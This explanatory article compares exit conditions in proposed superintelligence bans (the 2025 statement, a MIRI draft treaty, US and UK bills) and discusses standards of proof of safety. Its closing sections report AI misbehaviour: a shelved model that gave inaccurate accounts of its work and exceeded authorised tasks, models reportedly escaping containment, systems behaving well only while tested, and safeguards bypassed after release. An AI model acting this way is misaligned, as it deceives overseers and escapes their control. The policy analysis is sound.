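# Exit conditions in conditional bans on superintelligence

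## What an exit condition is and where this one came from

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, programming, persuasion and strategy. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the companies trying to build it. Aggressive forecasts put its arrival in the late 2020s, but some researchers doubt that current methods will lead to it at all. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira, the physicist Max Tegmark traced worries about superintelligence to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines far smarter than people would take control by default.

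Scientists who want a ban argue mainly from this problem of control. Tegmark claims that researchers are closer to building a superintelligent system than to knowing how to control one. He argued that societies could learn from accidents with fire and cars and add fire codes and seat belts afterwards, but that a system that does its own AI research and runs its own robot factories might not allow a second attempt. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner whom Nolan quoted, wants researchers to work out first how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposed Tegmark in the debate, finds superintelligence too vague a concept to write into a statute. He expects that by about 2030 a system will beat any person at coding and legal reasoning without posing the dangers Tegmark has in mind.

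### Four ways a ban can end

An exit condition is a fact or finding that must exist before anyone may lift a ban. A conditional ban states one or more of these conditions and stays in force until they hold. An unconditional ban, by contrast, lasts until it is repealed or amended. A sunset clause makes a ban expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. A scheduled review requires or allows somebody to reconsider the ban at a set time, but the ban continues unless they change it.

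| Type of ban | What ends it | Who has to act to end it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Repeal or amendment | The legislature, or the parties to a treaty | The ban continues |
| With a sunset clause | A date fixed in advance | Nobody; supporters must act to keep it | The ban expires |
| With a scheduled review | A decision that follows the review | The reviewers, then whoever has the power to change the law | The ban continues |
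| Conditional | A finding that the exit conditions hold | Whoever gathers the evidence, then whoever rules on it, and in some designs a legislature as well | The ban continues |

The last column shows the default, which is what happens to the ban if nobody takes a decision. If a legislature banned a technology and then deadlocked for twenty years, a five-year sunset clause would end the ban after year five. Under the other three designs, the ban would still be in force after twenty years, even if every review had taken place on time and the evidence had changed completely. A sunset clause therefore requires supporters of a ban to get a new decision to keep it, while the other designs require the people who want it lifted to get one.

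A conditional ban also needs more procedure than other kinds of ban. Someone has to gather evidence, and a person or body, called the certifier, needs the authority to rule that the evidence is enough. Drafters must then decide whether a favourable ruling lifts the ban automatically or only allows a legislature to vote on lifting it. In the second case, the ban also stays in force if the legislature does not act. Legislatures can usually repeal their own statutes whenever they have the votes, so an exit condition in ordinary law does not stop later legislators from ending a ban early, but it does give them a standard to follow that critics can hold them to.

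### The statement of October 2025

The best-known exit conditions for a ban on superintelligence come from the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in".

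The people who signed have little else in common. They include Bengio and two other prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. TIME counted more than 700 names at the announcement, including one current OpenAI employee. Tegmark, the institute's president, told CBS News in *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but didn't expect them to sign. By the end of the month, the total was close to 65,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

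Two web pages give different counts of the statement's signatures. The statement's website shows 71,390, of which 5,000 come from the same petition by the campaign group Ekō. A page on the Future of Life Institute's main website gives 134,015. Neither page dates its count, so the higher figure may be more recent. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the page where people sign and includes a partial breakdown.

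The signatories' phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary for ending the ban, but not sufficient. The ban should stay if either condition fails, but nobody is obliged to end it once both are met. For example, a government could accept that scientists agree and that the public approves, and still keep the ban because it feared mass unemployment, without departing from the text.

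Paraphrases tend to lose this. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the launch, which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, described a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable" and has public buy-in. "Until" suggests that the ban ends at that point. Hardin's wording also requires the technology itself to be safe, whereas the statement requires scientists to agree that its development will be. Either condition could be met without the other, since scientists could agree and be wrong, or most of them could still doubt a sound method.

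The first condition requires a consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely. The Daily Beast misquoted it as a consensus that superintelligence "can be developed safely and controllably", which one working method, shown to the satisfaction of specialists, would satisfy. The actual wording also requires a prediction about what developers will do in practice. Suppose a laboratory found a reliable way to control a superintelligent system, but using it doubled the cost of training. Whether superintelligence would be developed safely would then depend on whether every developer paid the extra cost, whether thieves could steal a model before the safeguards were in place, and whether governments enforced the rules. Computer scientists have no special authority on most of that. Read literally, the condition requires a consensus about institutions and incentives as much as about engineering.

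"Safely" and "controllably" are also separate requirements. A machine that reliably behaved well but that nobody could correct or switch off might be safe, but it would not be controllable. Neither word specifies how much risk is acceptable.

The statement also sets no numerical threshold for "broad" or "strong." "Broad" could mean two-thirds of AI researchers or nearly all of them, and the statement doesn't specify which disciplines count as scientific. It also doesn't specify whether the public is the electorate of one country or the population of the world, or whether public consent would be established by a poll, a vote, a legislature or a deliberative body. The institute published a poll of American adults with the statement, but the statement doesn't make a poll the test.

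The conditions hold when "there is" consensus and buy-in, but the signatories don't name anyone to declare that there is, which is the most important omission for how the clause works. They also set no date for reviewing the question, and they don't address what should happen if a consensus forms, the ban ends, and the consensus then breaks down.

Sources differ even on what would be banned. In the preamble, the institute describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The phrase in Hardin's press release is "most cognitive tasks", and TIME reported the organisers' definition as a system that surpasses human performance on all useful tasks. A ban that used "most" would take effect earlier than one that used "essentially all", perhaps by several generations of models.

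### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute had tried a different design two and a half years earlier. In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), the signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

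The letter asks for a pause of "at least" six months, which sets a minimum but no end date, so it is not a sunset clause. The closest it comes to an exit condition is that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with more confidence required as the possible effects grow. It does not define "we". The 2023 letter is more definite about procedure than its successor. It calls for laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols during the pause, and for outside experts to audit them. Systems that follow the protocols are to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", so the letter outlines both a certifier and a standard of proof. It does not make public consent a condition, although its signatories object to leaving such decisions to unelected technology executives.

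Critics found the gaps at once. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter didn't explain how anyone would verify a pause. Others asked what six months could achieve. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) conceded that the governance work the institute wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but the institute hoped a pause would help focus political will. It also suggested that the line could be an amount of computation used in training, which an inspector could measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME he argued that the issue was what happens once AI becomes smarter than humans, and that nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie.

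The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he described as caught in a "race to the bottom". The institute's 2025 statement targets superintelligence instead of the next generation of models, a change in line with Yudkowsky's objection. It also drops the fixed number of months, the protocols and the auditors. The newer ban would therefore cover less and could last far longer, and the statement is vaguer about how it would end.

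### Why the text leaves so much open

Part of the explanation is that the organisers, as TIME reported, kept the statement minimal to attract a broad and diverse set of signatories. Bannon and Rice would probably not have agreed on who should sit on a certifying panel, and choosing between a national poll and an international vote would have divided the signatories further. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, signed the statement even though he would have written a different one.

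The institute also said it wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people hold a view and also know that others hold it. The Center for AI Safety had earlier used the phrase for its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The center said it kept that text short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, similarly told TIME in 2025 that people already hold these beliefs but lack the freedom to state them out loud. He added that meaningful change would need regulation, which the institute's statement left to others.

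Some signatories understood that the statement was not a policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed because he thought it common sense and called it "not an actual detailed policy proposal". The blogger thezvi, who also signed and who collected Kokotajlo's remarks in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read it as a narrow request not to take a step that has a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under anything like present conditions. Tegmark defended the statement by arguing that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He seems right on this point, since an employer can check a birth certificate but there is no comparable document for a scientific consensus.

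Ball also objected to the exit clause itself. He said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply asked that nobody ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" condition troubled him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Kokotajlo had assumed that the drafters included the clause as a concession to people like Ball. If that guess about their motives is right, the exit conditions began as a phrase meant to soften the ban, and nobody designed them as a procedure.

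Because the statement is so brief, people who signed it disagree about what they signed. Russell wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and stressed that it was not a temporary pause. The wording allows both readings, with Russell emphasizing the conditions and the other writer the prohibition.

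Tegmark supplied some of the missing details in the debate with Ball. He proposed an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator. Companies would have to demonstrate that their systems meet safety standards, and independent experts with no money at stake would approve or reject the systems. The law would not even need to define superintelligence, he said, because it could list unacceptable harms, such as the overthrow of the government, and require each company to show that its system will not cause them. This proposal provides the missing certifier, but its test differs from the one in his institute's statement. A regulator's panel can approve a product while much of the profession disagrees, and it does not normally ask whether the public wants the product.

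The two conditions reappear in a March 2026 manifesto that Bengio, Branson and Rice also signed, as The News International reported in *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that in September 2026 a British MP introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence and two members of the US Congress announced one of their own.

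## How current proposals say a ban would end

Since the 2025 statement, campaigners and legislators have drafted at least four treaties or bills that would ban superintelligence or halt the computing behind it. None keeps both of the statement's exit conditions, scientific consensus and public consent. A draft treaty requires scientific consensus but not public consent. One American bill requires Congress to pass a list of other laws before the restrictions end. A second American bill and a British one would ban superintelligence with no exit condition.

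Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to show what the prohibition in the 2025 statement could look like in practice. They form the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system, tracks specialised chips and restricts some research. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the will to sign such a treaty today, and offer the text as an example for negotiators to rework.

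Both American bills come from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of AI data centres, the sites where companies train and run their models. In September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. That bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

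The British bill began as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a May 2026 draft from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting, and the group intends a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the bill to Parliament on 8 September as a private member's bill, which is introduced by an individual legislator rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support this one, although it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The draft is four months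 older than the bill Sobel presented, so some clauses may have changed.

### Superintelligence bans with no exit condition

Sanders and Casar's bill would "permanently ban" superintelligent AI and "temporarily pause" advanced AI development, according to a 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. At the launch three weeks later, Sanders again promised a permanent ban on superintelligence, in a release that also ran in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

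That part of the bill is therefore an unconditional ban. If by 2045 nearly every AI researcher agreed that superintelligence would be built safely, and a large majority of the public wanted it, both of the statement's conditions would be met. But anyone who built a superintelligent system in the United States would still risk up to 20 years in prison until Congress changed the law.

The September bill's permanent ban is a change for Sanders. Six months earlier, in the findings of S. 4214, he quoted the 2025 statement's call for a prohibition, including its exit clause, as one of several calls for regulation and "reasonable pauses". Some supporters of the September bill also sound less absolute than its sponsors. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

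The British draft also has no provision for lifting or suspending its ban on superintelligence. Section 7 makes it an offence to develop superintelligence, intentionally or through reckless disregard of the risk, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment for individuals. Under section 1, the Act's purpose is to "achieve and maintain" the prevention of superintelligence in the United Kingdom.

Sobel describes a more temporary ban than his draft bill would create. In PoliticsHome, he cited Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, who had said that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet, and wrote that his bill "gives legs to this plan". But the draft would apply in the same way whether or not researchers had solved the problem that Irving wants them to solve first.

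Drafters have reasons to leave out an exit condition. It would not bind a later Parliament or Congress, and a badly written one could give developers a weak test to pass. Drafters who cannot yet say what would count as proof of safety may prefer to leave the question to a later legislature that knows more. Without an exit condition, however, researchers have no stated target to work toward.

ControlAI's draft omits a test and also gives developers almost no credit for evidence of safety. Under section 7, a person accused of intentionally developing superintelligence could not plead that the work was meant to produce benefits or that it followed a voluntary code for limiting the risks. When judging recklessness under section 8, courts must consider any extra precautions the developer took, except those designed to manage the risks of superintelligence instead of preventing its development.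 A laboratory could therefore not defend itself by showing that it had an excellent method for controlling a superintelligent system. This is the reverse of the approval regime Tegmark proposed in his debate with Ball.

The legal definitions of superintelligence would mostly still cover a safe system, because they depend on what a system is able to do. Scher and colleagues' operational definition covers any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", even if it would never do so. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, likewise includes systems able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity.

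The British wording leaves slightly more room for argument. It covers a system that could seriously harm national security because it can overcome or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A defendant could argue that a system under reliable human control cannot cause such harm. A court might well reply that the definition depends on capabilities, and that people add control to a capable system and could also remove it.

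### What would have to happen first

The draft treaty comes closest to spelling out the statement's first condition. Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to last until the conditions around AI development are "no longer catastrophically dangerous", and they suggest four developments that might justify lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with a years-long record of solving problems
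- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

The proposal says that the exact details "remain open to debate" and that the conditions "may include" these items, so the list is a set of suggestions, not a legal test. World leaders might also want to require progress on unemployment, the concentration of power or geopolitical instability before allowing development to resume.

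Even as suggestions, the items clarify the phrase "will be done" in the 2025 statement, because they separate whether the methods work from whether developers would use them. The consensus concerns only the first question, which specialists can reasonably claim to answer. The controls on misuse and the monitored project address the second. If governments channelled all development of superintelligence through one supervised project, nobody would have to predict how a dozen competing companies would behave.

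The research record adds a minimum delay, which the statement doesn't have. If a team published a convincing alignment method next month, the consensus might form within a year, but the field would still lack a years-long record. Scher and colleagues don't say how many years are enough, or which solved problems would count. The list also omits public consent. Leaders could add it, as they could add unemployment, but a treaty that followed the list exactly could end even if most of the public opposed lifting the ban.

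How long the halt would need to last is uncertain, and Scher and colleagues say it could be decades. They accept that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They still want a treaty that allows for a long halt, because experts disagree about how hard alignment is and because governments would need years to deal with problems such as mass unemployment even if alignment turned out to be easy. They also consider the objection that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. They reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to work on it, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. It remains unclear how much trusted but limited systems could speed up the research, and the length of the ban could depend heavily on this.

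Sanders and Casar chose a much easier condition for ending the pause on advanced AI. The pause would last until a new federal regulator is "up and running" and has established clear rules and processes for reviewing models. No one would have to find that advanced AI is safe, so the government could meet the condition in a year or two if it wanted to, whatever the state of alignment research.

Companies would also face more restrictions after the pause than they did before it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that firms would have to submit their plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before public deployment. The department would then assess safety one model at a time, much as a medicines regulator assesses drugs.

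How much the companies would regain depends on which systems the permanent ban covers, and the sponsors' descriptions differ. Their one-page summary says superintelligence includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The 23 September release describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Under the summary's broader wording, the permanent ban could cover even the kind of system that Ball expects by about 2030, highly capable but not dangerous, which would then stay illegal after the pause ended.

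The bill would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Scher and colleagues report that existing models already lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. If regulators read the deception clause broadly, the law might still bar some companies from releasing their models after the pause until they had removed the capacity to deceive. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of banned capabilities, at least those such as resisting shutdown.

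S. 4214 has the most detailed exit clause, although it does not ban superintelligence. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, but they could carry on training models in the ones they already have. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity
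- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, including through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth among the American people
- new or upgraded data centres do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen the threat of climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities have the power to approve or reject each data centre
- data centres receive no government subsidies and create union jobs with strong labour standards

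One of these laws must also contain a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Press coverage tended to miss this requirement. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, an article on the website of the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a moratorium that would remain until Congress acts against the harmful effects of data centres. Under the bill's text, construction would still be illegal if Congress did everything on the list but left out the provision ending the moratorium.

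Sanders quotes the 2025 statement in the findings but includes neither of its conditions in the operative part. He does not require scientific consensus; the nearest substitute is product approval, with the "safe and effective" standard that Americans know from the regulation of medicines. He replaces public buy-in with a local right to accept or refuse a data centre. A town could reject one because of its noise or welcome one for the jobs, whatever most of the country thought about superintelligence.

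Some of the requirements are also so broad that no law could clearly meet them. A statute can create a fund for displaced workers, but whether the statute will "ensure" that AI benefits workers depends on wages and employment over many years. A strict reader could claim in any year that the condition had not yet been met, and a lenient one that passing the statute was enough.

### Who would decide

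Under S. 4214, Congress alone decides whether the new laws are good enough. The bill sets up no panel or agency to certify them, so members of Congress would show that they were satisfied by voting for the termination provision. That vote would probably end the moratorium even if the rest of the list remained undone, because a later law overrides conditions set in an earlier one. In 2029, for example, Congress could pass a single sentence terminating the moratorium and do nothing for workers or the climate. The termination provision therefore has nearly all of the legal effect, though the list would still have some political force, since opponents could point to every item that Congress had skipped.

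The Sanders-Casar bill would let the executive branch decide when the pause ends. Congress would create the department, but the pause would last until the department finished its rules. An advisory board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. Sanders described a larger role for the board when he promised rules "developed by the most knowledgeable scientists in our country", but in the summary of the bill, the board only advises the department, which establishes the rules.

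This arrangement makes the length of the pause depend heavily on who is president. An administration could write minimal rules quickly to let AI development resume, or keep consulting to prolong the pause. Companies would have a strong reason to press for quick rules, since they could not continue with their most advanced systems during the pause. The Associated Press reported that President Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight of AI, so a department under his control would more likely hurry than delay.

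The draft treaty would leave the decision to its main body, an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues chose this structure because these two countries' participation matters most and because a treaty is easier to adjust when few parties have to agree. The Council could admit more members, and could also invite other states to join its discussions and see sensitive information. Signatories outside the Council would accept the restrictions without a vote in it.

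A second organ, the Coalition Technical Body, would handle technical work under a Director-General whom the Council appoints for four years. This body would propose any relaxation of a training limit, and either the United States or China could veto it. Policy decisions that the Council itself initiates would need consensus. The two governments would have a similar power over individual projects, because medium-sized training runs would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

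These rules allow the restrictions to loosen gradually. The Technical Body could raise a threshold or authorise an exception for medical technology or self-driving cars, and the change would stand unless either government objected. But these changes could not make superintelligence legal, because Article I forbids the parties to develop it "by any means". To end that prohibition, the parties would have to change or abandon the commitment.

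The double veto protects each government from a decision it considers reckless, but it also lets either government refuse without giving a scientific reason. If alignment researchers in both countries agreed that the problem was solved, and American companies were better placed to use the solution, China could block any relaxation to avoid falling behind. The United States could do the same if the positions were reversed. The suggested consensus among scientists could inform the Council, but the voting rules would not compel either member to act on it.

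In Britain, only Parliament could end the main ban, by repealing or amending the Act. The Home Secretary would control most of the detailed restrictions, and the draft makes several of them easier to tighten than to relax. The minister must list four abilities as warning signs of superintelligence: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The minister may add more with the approval of both Houses, but cannot remove these four. The minister can also place a company that supplies computing power under monitoring by sending it a notice, but needs a vote in Parliament to take it off the register.

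### Review dates and defaults

The British draft contains more dates than any of the other texts. Section 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions that AI developers must take, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Before making these rules, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment", which explains the dangers, how each precaution would reduce them, and why the rules restrict no more than necessary. The Home Secretary must review this assessment at least every six months, and again whenever the rules change substantially.

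This scheduled review could loosen the rules as well as tighten them, because the minister has to justify the burden on developers each time. However, it covers only the precautions. If a review found the risk much lower than before, it could shorten the list of things developers must do, but developing superintelligence would still be an offence.

Section 29 contains a form of sunset clause. If an AI system approaches a level of ability that threatens national security, the Home Secretary may order its developer to stop an activity or switch off equipment for up to six months, even if the developer has broken no rule. The order then expires unless the Home Secretary reviews it, finds that the danger continues and gives Parliament written reasons for renewing it. The Home Secretary may renew an order any number of times, so it could in principle last for many years.

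The draft's other deadlines concern enforcement and diplomacy. The government must test its emergency plans every six months, host or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half of the year, and report annually on its efforts to secure a worldwide ban. None of these duties requires anyone to ask whether the ban is still needed. Section 32 also lists what the international agreement should contain, including inspections and ways to bring in reluctant countries, but the list has no review date or way to end the agreement.

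S. 4214 would require the Secretary of Energy to report to Congress every three months on each data centre's energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies. These figures would help Congress judge some of the environmental and labour conditions, but not whether AI products were safe. Congress would not have to debate the moratorium after receiving the reports.

The bill's export restrictions follow a separate timetable. The Commerce Secretary would have to block sales of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those on the bill's list. The rule depends on the other country's laws, not on the American moratorium, so it could continue after construction resumed in the United States. It would also take effect on the day the bill became law, before the United States had passed the laws it was asking other countries to match.

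In all of these texts, the main prohibition continues if nobody makes a decision. However, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the Director-General change the limits on training immediately when waiting would create a security risk, and such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. If a new technique allowed developers to build dangerous systems with far less computation, the Director-General could lower the limit at once, but a single veto would restore the old limit a month later. A deadlock between the United States and China would then leave the ban formally in force but easier to evade.

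Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the treaty might end before its conditions are met. Governments may suspect that a secret project is close to building superintelligence, and would then have to weigh that danger against the danger of nullifying the agreement and building it themselves. If they nullified it, the ban would end because trust had broken down, possibly before anyone knew how to control superintelligence.

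### The provisions compared

The Sanders-Casar bill appears twice in the table because its ban and its pause end differently.

| Text | What it bans | Exit condition | Certifier | Who decides | Default | Review dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Superintelligence, large training runs and some AI research | Suggestions only: a record in alignment research, consensus on methods, misuse controls and a monitored global project | None named for these conditions | The United States and China, each with a veto | Ban continues | None attached to the suggested conditions; emergency changes lapse after 30 days without approval |
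| Sanders-Casar: ban | Superintelligence | None; the sponsors call the ban permanent | None | Congress, by repeal or amendment | Ban continues | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Sanders-Casar: pause | Development of advanced AI | A working regulator with clear rules and model reviews | The new department, in effect | The department, by completing its rules | Pause continues | None in the sponsors' summary |
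| UK bill, May 2026 draft | Superintelligence and research into automating AI development | None | None | Parliament, by repeal or amendment | Ban continues; emergency orders expire after at most six months | Precautions at least every six months; none for the ban |
| S. 4214 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Laws on product approval, workers and data centres, plus an express termination provision | None besides Congress | Congress, by passing those laws | Moratorium continues | Quarterly reports on data centres; none for the moratorium |

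## What would count as proof of safety

Neither the 2025 statement nor the later treaty and bills give a numerical threshold for "safe". A certifier could therefore require certainty that a system will never cause a catastrophe, a risk below a stated number, or a risk lower than that of continuing the ban. The choice could lengthen or shorten the ban by decades, because evidence that easily meets one standard may fall far short of another.

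### Certainty, a limit or a comparison

A certifier who demanded certainty would keep the ban for as long as anyone could describe a way for the system to cause a catastrophe, even if researchers had cut the risk a thousandfold. Although this standard has an obvious appeal when the feared outcome is human extinction, regulators don't apply it to aircraft, reactors or medicines.

That kind of progress counts toward meeting a numerical limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes one such limit, a societal risk curve, which sets how many accidents of each size a society will tolerate per year. Three prominent supporters of the 2025 statement, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, co-wrote the paper, so they have also worked on what would satisfy the statement.

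Choosing a limit for acceptable risk is difficult. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They point out that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. This suggests a limit of one in several thousand, or lower, since a nuclear accident would kill far fewer people. But even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Engineers can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority on whether the rest of the world should accept it.

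Drafters would also have to state what time period and how many systems the number covers. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to about 1% over a century. If fifty developers each ran a system with that annual risk, and the risks were independent, the total risk over the century would be close to 40%.

The comparative standard includes the dangers of the ban itself, mainly that a covert project might build superintelligence with no precautions. Suppose the chance of this is 1% a year and half of such projects would end in catastrophe. The ban then carries a risk of catastrophe of about 0.5% a year, or nearly 10% over twenty years. If researchers had a method with a 5% risk, a government that compared it with twenty more years of the ban would lift the ban. A certifier with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would reject the method, because its risk is 500 times the limit.

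Twenty more years is probably the wrong comparison, however, because the government could reconsider the ban next year. If another year of research would cut the method's risk from 5% to 4%, waiting would reduce risk by more than it added. The one-year comparison favours lifting the ban only once another year of research would reduce the method's risk by less than covert projects would add in that year.

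This standard also becomes easier to meet as enforcement gets worse. A government that wanted to build superintelligence could neglect inspections for a few years and then cite the covert projects as a reason to end the ban. The wording of the 2025 statement does not allow the comparison, because its condition of a consensus on safety would still not be met if scientists agreed that superintelligence was dangerous but that the ban had become more dangerous.

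### A track record with weaker systems

The most familiar evidence of safety is a long run without accidents. Suppose testers run a system n times without a serious failure, and the trials are independent and share the same unknown probability of failure. The testers can then be 95% confident that this probability is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A system with failure probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing all n trials. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

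After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials. One failure would raise that to about 47,000.

Informal reasoning from track records often overstates safety. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. With 95% confidence, that record shows only that the rate is below three in a million. A car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of passing the same test. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that the result holds only while conditions stay the same. For example, human drivers might get used to autonomous cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

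The method does not work safely if the first serious failure may be irreversible, because the tests themselves could cause that failure. Suppose testers gave a superintelligent system 30,000 real-world tasks, each of which gave it an opportunity to cause a catastrophe. If its true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the tests would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Even if the system were ten times safer, the chance would be about 26%.

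They could avoid this by testing weaker systems, or by testing the real one in a simulation, but neither would directly measure how the real system behaves after release. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. A weaker system could therefore have an excellent record because those problems never arose. In a simulation, the system might detect that it is being tested and behave well until its release. If so, even 30,000 successful trials would not show that it was safe.

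Testers also miss failures that nobody is hiding. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for several months.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in September 2026 shows that testing can find problems before release, and that one model's safety record is a poor predictor of the next one's. The company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of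 safety systems, said that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

The tests let OpenAI find the problems in time to cancel an October launch, but the company had already built the model. A certifier deciding whether to lift a ban on development would need the evidence before anyone built the system. The newer model also did worse than the older one on some measures, so safety does not reliably improve from one generation to the next.

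Testing current systems also carries risk. According to Free Press Journal, two OpenAI models had escaped containment since July and breached Hugging Face, a platform for software developers. If developers cannot reliably contain the models they have now, simulated tests of a superintelligent one would be much riskier than they sound.

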